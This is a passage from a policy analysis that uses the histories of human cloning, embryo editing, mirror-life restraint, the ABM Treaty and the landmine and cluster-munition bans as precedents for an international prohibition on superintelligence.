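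It may be somewhat easier to find an existing revulsion on which to base a ban on superintelligence. Wallach's proposed principle that machines should not make life and death decisions has wide appeal, and Crootof notes that people have long feared artificial beings such as Frankenstein's monster. But she also notes that people have long imagined such beings as helpers, and many people now use AI every day. Revulsion against a machine that kills is also hard to transfer to one that a company offers as a scientist or doctor.

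Nuclear weapons are the more obvious comparison, because people already fear that they could cause a catastrophe for everyone, but the leading powers have kept theirs and regard them as a source of security and rank. A government told that superintelligence is like the atomic bomb may conclude that it needs to develop it first. The picture of the gassed soldiers created no such temptation, because no army in 1994 was hoping to gain an advantage from mustard gas.

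## Human reproductive cloning: restraint without a global treaty

There is no confirmed case of a cloned human, although scientists have cloned mammals from adult cells since 1996. No worldwide treaty forbids human cloning, though many people believe one does. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The UN News headline *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) may have encouraged the mistake, even though the article described the declaration as non-binding in its first sentence.

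Cloning is therefore a precedent for restraint, but not for a treaty. How strongly it supports prohibiting superintelligence depends on why nobody has cloned a person.

### From a sheep to a European ban

Researchers at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh fused a cell from an adult sheep's udder with an egg from which they had removed the nucleus. According to AnimalResearch.info's *Cloning Dolly the sheep*, they made 277 such fusions, which produced 29 early embryos. They transferred these to 13 surrogate mothers, and one lamb was born. Dolly was born in July 1996, and the researchers announced her birth the following February.

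Less than eleven months later, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a ban for signature. Article 1 of its *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being". In the preamble, the governments described human cloning only as something that "may become a technical possibility", so the protocol is one of the few treaties on a technology that nobody had yet built.

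The protocol entered into force in March 2001, but many important countries have not joined. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 ratifications. France, Italy and seven other countries have signed without ratifying, and Britain, Germany and Russia have not signed. The United States and Japan, which were also free to join, have not signed either. Any party can leave with three months' notice.

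One obstacle was that states could ratify the cloning protocol only if they also ratified its parent treaty, the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which bars the creation of human embryos for research. Britain supported a ban on cloned babies, but it licenses scientists to create embryos for research and keep them for up to 14 days. To join the protocol, it would have had to change its law or negotiate an exception to the convention.

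### How the UN lost a treaty on cloned babies

The same dispute defeated the attempt at a worldwide treaty. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN to negotiate a convention against reproductive cloning, or cloning to produce a baby. Almost no government defended the practice. But cloning for research begins the same way, with a scientist putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Instead of implanting the embryo, the scientist takes stem cells from it after several days, which destroys it.

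Britain, China and others wanted to allow research cloning because stem cells from cloned embryos might lead to treatments. The United States and Costa Rica led a group that wanted to ban it because they considered it the destruction of human life. The United States also argued that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be hard to enforce, because once laboratories were making cloned embryos for research, someone could start a pregnancy by implanting one.

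By the autumn of 2003, 45 states had backed a draft resolution for a total ban and 14 had backed a rival draft, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. On 6 November Iran, speaking for the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed 80 to 79. France and Germany voted to postpone debate on the treaty they had proposed, apparently because they feared that the total ban would win.

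The General Assembly shortened the delay to a year, after which governments could agree only to work on a declaration. The declaration passed on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. In it, the Assembly asked states to outlaw all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that considers research cloning compatible with both can read this as permission. According to the UN's record of the debate, South Africa's delegate called the wording deliberately ambiguous, and Britain's said it would not affect his country's research.

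Singapore's delegate complained that all states still wanted to ban reproductive cloning but that others had "hijacked" the effort. Supporters of the broader ban could have accepted the narrow one and argued about research cloning later, but they had a reason to refuse, since a treaty against reproductive cloning alone might have made research cloning look respectable.

Governments negotiating over AI might likewise agree that nobody should build a machine beyond human control and still disagree about which advanced research to forbid. The American point about enforcement also applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. Cloning research becomes reproduction only when a doctor transfers the embryo to a woman's womb, whereas a developer might produce a forbidden system just by training a permitted one for longer.

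### What has held in place of a treaty

Many countries have their own laws against reproductive cloning, though some passed them late or with difficulty. The British government thought its 1990 embryology act covered cloning until a judge ruled in November 2001 that an embryo made without fertilisation fell outside the act's definition. Parliament passed an emergency law within weeks. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted for a total ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one because its members, like those of the UN, were divided over research cloning. Some American states have bans, and the Food and Drug Administration claims the power to stop any attempt at reproductive cloning.

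Doctors and scientists also face limits outside the criminal law. Anyone attempting to clone a person would need a fertility clinic, human eggs and women willing to carry the embryos. Clinics and doctors can lose their licences, funders can withdraw grants, and journals can refuse to publish the results. A scientist who cares about a career has little to gain from cloning a baby, which colleagues would regard as an abuse.

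These limits did not deter everyone. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist, claimed in 2009 that he had transferred cloned embryos to four women without achieving a lasting pregnancy. If his account is true, the norm did not keep him from trying, and he failed because of poor technique.

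Attempts to clone monkeys give the best idea of how hard it would be to clone a human. In January 2018, Chinese scientists announced two macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the first primates cloned by the method used for Dolly. The team used cells from a fetus, according to Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018). They also tried adult cells, which would be needed to copy a living adult, but GeekWire reported that those clones lived only a few hours. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) and *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describe later attempts by members of the same institute.

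| Clone and donor cell | Embryos transferred | Live births | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, adult cell (Dolly) | 29 | 1 | AnimalResearch.info |
| Crab-eating macaque, fetal cells | 79 | 2 | Axios |
| Crab-eating macaque, adult cells | 181 | 2, both dead within hours | GeekWire |
| Crab-eating macaque, gene-edited cells | 325 | 5 | Liu and colleagues |
| Rhesus macaque, standard method | 484 | 1, dead within a day | Liao and colleagues |

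Even the successful 2018 attempt to clone monkeys used 21 surrogate mothers to produce two living babies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist, told the Guardian that the method was "so inefficient, so hazardous and unsafe" that he doubted it was justified even in monkeys. Liao and colleagues traced many of the losses to defects in the cells that form the placenta. They replaced those cells with ones from ordinary embryos and obtained a healthy male that was still alive more than two years later. The technical barrier is slowly falling, but one survivor would not persuade a responsible doctor to try the method on women.

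There has also been little demand for human cloning. Infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person with the same genes. The Roslin Institute has stopped cloning even animals because other techniques have replaced it, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Celebrating Dolly the Sheep's legacy, 25 years on*. No government would gain a military or economic advantage by being the first to clone a person, so none has had to worry that a rival might do it first.

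Law, medical practice, technical difficulty and lack of interest have all held back human reproductive cloning for three decades, so it is hard to say how much the norm against it achieved by itself. Technical difficulty and lack of interest do less to hold back superintelligence. Companies already spend heavily on AI, customers want more capable systems, and governments fear falling behind.

### One researcher breaks a similar norm

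Editing an embryo's genes is a better test of professional restraint than cloning, because the technique is easier and more people want what it might offer. CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, works on embryos from ordinary IVF. If a scientist edits an embryo early enough and a woman carries it to term, the child can pass the change to later generations. Article 13 of the European biomedicine convention forbids such heritable changes, but China is not a party.

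In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. A third edited child was born the following year. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from infecting his child. Chinese investigators later said he had forged his ethics approval. A court sent him to prison for three years.

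He Jiankui broke Chinese guidelines from 2003 that prohibited doctors from implanting gene-edited embryos. The guidelines carried no criminal penalty of their own, and the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had also agreed that it would be irresponsible to make edited babies before researchers had resolved the safety problems and society had reached broad consensus. Several American scientists learned of He's plans before the births, and some advised him to stop, but none made the plans public.

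After the scandal, governments and scientists restated the norm and strengthened parts of it. China amended its criminal code in 2021 to punish people who implant edited or cloned human embryos. The organisers of the 2023 genome-editing summit in London declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". No births of other edited children have been confirmed since He's experiments, so punishment and disapproval may have discouraged imitators.

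He Jiankui's desire for recognition made his work easier to detect. He registered his trial and prepared videos for the public, and a journalist found the registration just before the announcement. A researcher who preferred secrecy might have escaped notice for years. He seriously wronged three children by exposing them to unknown risks, but the harm was limited, and other people could still decide whether it would happen again.

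### The companies returning to embryo editing

By 2025 companies had begun to test the norm again. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that reportedly considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

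At Origin's laboratory in New York, scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test whether gene editors can correct the mutations behind inherited diseases. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie wants to convince the world that the benefits of embryo editing outweigh the risks. Using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy remains illegal in the United States, but the federal barrier is weaker than it sounds because it rests on a budget clause that Congress has to renew every year. The clause bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to run such trials.

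Preventive has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that draws on reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Independent. The company has considered doing research in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no plans to implant embryos for now and will publish its safety results before considering trials.

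In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They had commercial as well as ethical reasons, since another scandal could damage public trust in treatments that do not affect future generations. The moratorium relies on governments to write it into law and on companies not to move to countries that haven't.

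Embryo editing, once an individual's secret experiment, now attracts investment. The companies say they will first prove that the technique is safe, and they may be sincere. But each now has employees and investors who would benefit if the rule changed. Cloning never had nearly as many such people, and AI already has far more.

### Pauses that began with scientists

Scientists have sometimes asked for restraint before governments showed any interest. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer might escape from laboratories. As far as anyone could tell, researchers complied.

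In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments judged more dangerous, and to keep postponing the riskiest ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and later relaxed them as no evidence of the feared hazards appeared.

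Asilomar is a precedent for a short pause that lets researchers work out how to continue. Conditions for such a pause were unusually good because few laboratories could do the experiments, the same public agencies funded many of them, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The pause still had no effect on the secret Soviet germ weapons programme, whose scientists took up genetic engineering in the same decade.

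Those who warn about mirror-image bacteria go further, because they want nobody to build the organisms unless strong evidence shows they would be safe. Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

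In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in Science, along with a 299-page technical report. Several had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds while studying the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists acknowledged that a mirror bacterium would have fewer usable nutrients, but concluded that a robust one might still spread. British government science advisers have said that the reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells, according to KZ24's Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

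No mirror organism exists yet. In 2024 the scientists estimated that one was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the risks, but there is still no treaty. Supporters of restrictions have proposed that countries refuse to fund mirror organisms and that suppliers screen orders for the necessary materials.

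Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a plan by RAND, an American research institute, for the United States to approach China about joint restraint and to share risk assessments openly. The RAND researchers argue that governments cannot wait for warning signs, because containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Their argument is the closest existing parallel to the case for prohibiting superintelligence. If governments acted on it, they would be banning mirror life mainly because it might cause an irreversible global catastrophe.

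Even when scientists agree that an organism is dangerous, preventing its creation may be difficult. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" about the danger, yet researchers have not settled which research to restrict. Chemists want to keep making mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some of the tools for producing these molecules in quantity would also help someone build a mirror cell. But a ban on creating the bacterium would leave those scientists most of the medical benefits they hope for, and no large company depends on creating it.

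### Professional norms and superintelligence

A professional norm works mainly because funders, colleagues and licensing boards can refuse to cooperate with people who break it. AI researchers need no licence, and large AI companies can pay for their own work and release products without a journal's approval. More importantly, some of the leading firms openly want to build superintelligence. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning its aim towards it, and Meta named a research division after it later that year. A researcher who joins such a project is doing what the employer wants, whereas He Jiankui had to deceive his institution.

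A norm is also less likely to hold when more groups can build the technology. If each group independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of breaking the norm, the chance that all of them comply for ten years is about 61 per cent with five groups and 13 per cent with twenty. That rate of breaches would be tolerable for cloning, because authorities could punish the offender and protect the child, but too high for mirror bacteria or superintelligence if a single breach might be irreversible.

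The invented numbers omit the size of AI projects, which could make a norm more effective in AI. He needed only a few collaborators, whereas a leading AI project currently needs a large skilled staff and expensive data centres. Many people would therefore know about a forbidden project, and some might report it or refuse to work on it. But until a law exists, they would have nothing to report about a project that a company has already announced.

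## The ABM Treaty: two rivals restrain an emerging technology

In the late 1960s the two strongest military powers were both building defences against nuclear missiles, whereas no government was trying to clone people. The Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow, and in 1967 the United States decided to deploy a light system. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side at most 200 interceptors and forbade several kinds of more advanced defence that neither had deployed.

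The treaty mainly limited an emerging technology, but it also preemptively banned later forms of it. It is a closer precedent for the United States and China restraining AI than the bans on blinding lasers or seabed weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both already invested money and prestige in the technology. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew.

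### Why more defence could buy no more safety

In the 1960s the only practical way to stop a missile's warhead was to fire another missile at it. According to the press report *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, McNamara, the American defence secretary, pointed out that an enemy could defeat any such system by sending more warheads or dummies than the defender had interceptors.

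Suppose two rivals can each fire 1,000 warheads, and one builds 1,000 interceptors that each have an even chance of hitting. The interceptors would stop about 500 warheads, so the other side could add 500 more to get 1,000 through again. In general, *pn* extra warheads cancel out *n* interceptors that each succeed with probability *p*.

If a warhead and an interceptor each cost $10 million, the defence costs $10 billion and the extra warheads needed to offset it cost $5 billion. If both sides build defences and offset each other's, each spends $15 billion and remains as exposed as before. A treaty banning defences would save each side that money.

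American officials at first estimated that a defence would cost the United States two to ten times what the Soviet Union would pay to overcome it. A later top-secret paper, published by the National Security Archive, put the two costs at about equal. The case for a mutual limit holds even at equal costs, which in the example would raise the waste to $20 billion a side. It depends on the rival being able to afford a response and being sure to make one.

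Time's *The ABM* describes two missile defense schemes that McNamara presented in 1967. One would cost $12.2 billion and might cut American deaths in a nuclear war from as many as 120 million to 40 million. The other would cost $21.7 billion and might cut them to 30 million. Both estimates assumed that the Soviet Union would not respond.

A missile defence that is useless against a full attack can still be dangerous, because it works better against weakened retaliation. Suppose a side with 1,000 interceptors strikes first and destroys four-fifths of its rival's 1,500 warheads. It can then fire three interceptors at each of the remaining 300. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, only one warhead in eight gets through, or about 38. In a crisis, a government might be tempted to strike first, and a rival that feared this might try to strike even sooner.

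Many American strategists therefore came to see mutual vulnerability as a source of safety. As long as each country could devastate the other even after being attacked, neither had much reason to start a war.

### How Soviet opinion changed

In January 1964 William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, suggested to the Soviet ambassador over lunch that both countries renounce large missile defences. Moscow at first opposed the idea, according to Nazarkin (2021), a Soviet negotiator, in his memoir *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. He sums up the Soviet view as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

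Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, took the same position in London in February 1967. When British ministers asked him to consider halting missile defence, he called the American preference for cheaper offensive weapons "obscurantism and misanthropy", according to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). But he also said he understood that defences were costly and that building them on one side encouraged more missiles on the other. His government acted on this American reasoning several years later.

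That June, President Lyndon Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had made the case to Soviet leaders for limiting defences. McNamara explained the case over lunch. According to Read, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin replied that he would agree only if the two sides considered offensive and defensive weapons together. He also wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first.

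Kosygin had a practical reason to object, because the United States was well ahead in offensive missiles and a limit on defences alone would have left the Soviet Union exposed to a larger force. That gap soon narrowed. Time reported that by 1969 the Soviet Union had tripled its land-based missiles in little more than two years.

Soviet engineers had also learned how hard missile defence was. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm or exhaust the interceptors. Burr (2001), *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, includes the declassified analysis. American scientists had been making the same argument to Soviet colleagues at private meetings for years, though it is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with the engineers' own experience.

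The Americans were not fully convinced either. Henry Kissinger told President Nixon in 1969 that a complete ban was "probably not in our interest", and the administration wanted twelve missile defence sites. Congress was reluctant to pay, and the programme survived a Senate vote that August only because the vice president broke a tie. White House staff estimated in 1971 that, in the worst case, four sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence.

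The eventual deal resulted partly from miscalculation. In April 1970 the United States offered to let each side defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get more money from Congress. The Soviet delegation showed interest almost at once. Washington then spent more than a year seeking better terms, including four sites for itself and one for Moscow, a proposal the Soviet negotiators thought absurd.

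### What the treaty allowed and what it banned

Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to build a missile defense of their whole territory or to prepare the base for one. Each country could have one site around its capital and another around a field of long-range missiles, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 the two governments agreed to keep only one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress voted to close in 1975, soon after the Army had finished it.

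The strictest limits were on radars. A nationwide defence needs very large radars, which take years to build, so banning them gives each side advance notice if the other is preparing to break out of the treaty. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, so that they could detect an incoming attack but would be little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

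Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile defences. But Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that "development" began only when engineers took a prototype out of the laboratory for field testing. Neither side could see inside the other's laboratories, so a stricter rule would have been unenforceable. Superintelligence may become dangerous while still in the laboratory, so a ban that applied only from field testing onwards could come too late.

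In the summer of 1971, officials in Washington argued over how the treaty should treat weapons nobody had invented yet. Smith wanted it to cover "all conceivable systems", while the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any restriction. Nixon chose a compromise that would ban exotic weapons such as lasers in space but let scientists work on fixed lasers on the ground. Burr's documents show that Nixon also told his delegation to avoid discussing the subject in detail, so as not to reveal American interest.

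The result was Agreed Statement D, one of several notes attached to the treaty (*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). If either side created defences "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement. This wording covered future inventions without describing them, but it did not make clear whether a country could build such a defence while the discussion went on.

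### Checking from a distance

Under Article XII, each party checked the other's compliance without inspections, using its own national technical means, such as satellites and radars outside the other's borders. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. A Standing Consultative Commission of American and Soviet officials met in private to address doubts about compliance.

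For about ten years this worked fairly well. In 1975 American officials complained that Soviet crews were using an air-defence radar during ballistic missile tests, which could have turned an anti-aircraft system into a missile defence. The activity stopped soon afterwards. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, writes that most such complaints fell into grey areas and the two governments settled several by agreeing on more exact definitions. Critics, including the Heritage Foundation in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, still worried that the Soviet Union could gain an advantage through many small violations.

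In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a huge early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia and facing across Soviet territory, which clearly breached the treaty. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. Later accounts from the Soviet side suggest that planners chose the site mostly because a radar in the far north would have cost much more.

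The United States detected a large violation before the radar worked, using only its own satellites, but the Soviet Union took six years to admit it. That delay was tolerable because one unfinished radar could not defend a country. It also helped that the radar was an enormous building with no convincing civilian purpose, whereas a data centre can have one.

### The fight over "other physical principles"

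Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983. Its researchers hoped to destroy missiles with lasers and other weapons, some of them in orbit, so the work was likely to conflict with Article V. In October 1985, Reagan's administration announced a "broad interpretation" of the treaty. Under this interpretation, Article V covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, and Agreed Statement D covered anything newer. The United States would therefore be free to develop and test laser weapons in space, and would need to discuss limits only before deploying them.

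The older, narrow reading was more natural. Article II defines a missile defence by its function and describes it as "currently" made up of interceptors, launchers and radars, which implies that other devices could come later. Smith had insisted on defining the whole system, warning his Soviet counterpart that the treaty might otherwise limit only those three components. Reagan said openly that he wanted a different reading because the narrow one "could interfere with and set us back in what we were trying to accomplish".

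The narrow reading survived, but Podvig credits this more to the US Senate than to the Soviet Union. Senators objected to a president changing the meaning of a treaty after they had approved it. Canfil's experiment with lawyers suggested that general wording helps old rules apply to new technology. The broad interpretation shows that such wording comes under heavy pressure when a government badly wants the technology, and that defending a treaty may depend on institutions inside the country that wants to escape it. China has no legislature that could restrain its government in this way.

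The dispute also held up cuts in offensive weapons. Gorbachev offered deep reductions if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty, at first for 15 to 20 years and then, at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, for ten. The Americans later offered at most seven years. Nazarkin thought it awkward to sign a treaty about not leaving another treaty, and proposed that Moscow declare it would abandon the cuts if Washington broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government adopted this approach in September 1989, which removed an obstacle to the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. Podvig (2013) concludes from Soviet documents that Reagan's programme complicated arms control instead of speeding it up.

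In the 1990s the problem became how to define defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty permitted. The United States proposed that a system should be permitted unless its makers had tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia also wanted to limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometres per second. In 1995, while the two were still arguing, the Pentagon declared that its new THAAD interceptor complied with the treaty, although it had decided in 1993 that testing the interceptor would not comply. The two governments signed protocols in 1997 that left the status of faster systems unresolved, and these never entered into force.

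### The American exit and what followed

Article XV let either party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

Russia called the decision a mistake but kept to the 1991 reductions, despite having reserved the right to abandon them. It did renounce START II, a later agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty had allowed but in places where the treaty had prohibited them.

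Russia's longer-term reaction was closer to what McNamara had predicted. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a manoeuvring glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Some of these projects had begun before the withdrawal, and Putin had other reasons to publicise them, but all the weapons were meant to get past missile defences.

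In May 2025 Donald Trump announced the Golden Dome, a missile defence of the whole country with interceptors in orbit, at an estimated cost of $175 billion. Articles I and V of the ABM Treaty would have prohibited the nationwide coverage and the orbital interceptors. On 5 February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired without a successor. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited either side's strategic weapons or its defences against them.

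### Thirty years of restraint, or a pause

Supporters see the treaty as the beginning of serious nuclear arms control. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* (2019) counts it among the first restrictions on the superpowers' strategic forces. Kissinger defended it to Congress in 1972, arguing that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to build more missiles.

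The record on missiles is mixed, since both countries added thousands of warheads in the fifteen years after the treaty. They might have added still more if they had faced a nationwide defence. The cuts of 1991 came while the treaty was in force, and the Soviet Union said publicly that they depended on it. But Russia's restraint when the treaty ended in 2002 suggests that the cuts depended on it less than Moscow had claimed.

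Critics reply that the treaty only stopped the two countries from building things that did not work. American briefing notes from May 1972, transcribed as *Special SALT Brief* (1972), support this view, saying that the United States could leave if the Soviet threat grew and that "nothing is lost; in fact, we gain time". Some critics also thought the treaty had outlived its purpose once the Cold War ended. Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint global defence in 1992, and the Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* called the treaty a "formidable obstacle" to that plan.

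The United States built few interceptors after 2002, which supports the critics because it suggests that cost and technical difficulty would have limited American defences even without the treaty. But this was harder to see in 1969, when the Kremlin reportedly planned to buy more than 5,000 interceptors and Nixon wanted twelve sites. Fear of the other side's programme could have driven both countries to build expensive systems that barely worked. The treaty removed much of that fear, though it could not last once a president believed that a limited defence would work and that Russia would tolerate it.

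### A shared belief and a six-month exit

By 1972 each superpower knew that the other could destroy it, and could count the other's missiles. Governments have no comparable shared belief about superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after they had become vulnerable to each other, and that the major powers are unlikely to agree on AI until they share some idea of "AI stability". The United States and China have not agreed on what would make AI stable, though they have agreed to talk about it.

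Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz's review also cites, think a kind of mutual vulnerability could emerge anyway. If each power could sabotage the other's data centres, neither could expect to reach superintelligence unopposed. As with missiles, a fairly cheap attack could undo an expensive project. This deterrent would work only if each side could find the other's project in time and was willing to risk war by attacking it.

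The earlier two-state example suggested that a treaty would have a firmer basis if governments shared the belief that superintelligence is very hard to control. Soviet leaders came to share the American view of missile defence partly by trying to build a system and finding that it could be beaten. A failed interceptor did Moscow no harm, but governments could not safely test superintelligence by building it.

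A withdrawal clause like the ABM Treaty's, which required six months' notice, would be a bigger problem in a ban on superintelligence than it was in 1972. The United States put its first interceptor into an Alaskan silo in July 2004, more than two and a half years after giving notice, and a handful of interceptors posed no threat to Russia's arsenal. If a state could train a superintelligent system within six months of leaving a ban, its rivals would have at most a year's warning, and less if the state had secretly started early.

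Rivals would also respond differently. Russia could answer an American defence by improving its missiles, which restored the balance. If a country resumed work on superintelligence, the obvious response would be for its rivals to resume theirs, which would add to the danger a superintelligence treaty was meant to prevent. Drafters could propose a longer notice period or no right to withdraw, but the Americans would not promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for even ten years, and several European states have recently used a six-month clause to leave the landmine treaty.

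## Treaties adopted without the leading military powers

The ABM Treaty needed only two governments to agree, and it ended when one of them left. Since the 1990s, smaller states and campaign groups have instead written bans without the countries that own most of the weapons, covering landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. All three weapons already existed, so these treaties are precedents for banning a technology without the leading powers, but not for banning it before it exists. This method could appeal to people who want to prohibit superintelligence, because it does not require the United States or China to agree first.

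### Leaving the consensus forum

In May 1996, the CCW review conference that had produced the laser ban agreed only to restrict landmines, because any state that wanted to keep its mines could block a complete ban. That October, about fifty governments met in Ottawa, where Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997.

The final talks on the landmine treaty, held in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States took part and asked for several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when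 a person steps on or comes near them. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten.

Norway took the same route for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets, many of which don't explode until someone disturbs them. After parties to the CCW failed in 2006 to agree on negotiating a ban, Norway invited willing governments to separate talks, and 107 states adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008. American allies obtained a clause that lets them fight alongside countries that still use the weapons. Supporters of a nuclear ban went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, and 122 states voted for the treaty text in July 2017.

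Supporters of these treaties rely on stigma to influence countries that have not joined. They hope that allies will object to the weapon, customers will stop buying it and banks will stop lending to its makers, until even non-members find it too embarrassing to use. The membership figures below come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) and WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

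| Treaty | In force since | Parties in late 2026 | Major states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | 1999 | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 2010 | 112 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Turkey, Ukraine |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | 2021 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### What changed for landmines

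More than 50 countries have made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, four of those that stopped (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States) never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

Trade in antipersonnel mines also shrank, but not only because of the treaty. The United States banned exports of the mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty and in the same month that six organisations founded the campaign. The treaty may have helped to keep that ban in place until November 2024. In 2022 the Biden administration used the treaty's language when it promised not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside the Korean Peninsula to do what the treaty prohibits. This is good evidence that stigma can influence a non-member, but the United States had not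 used the mines on a large scale since the Gulf War of 1991, so the promise required little change.

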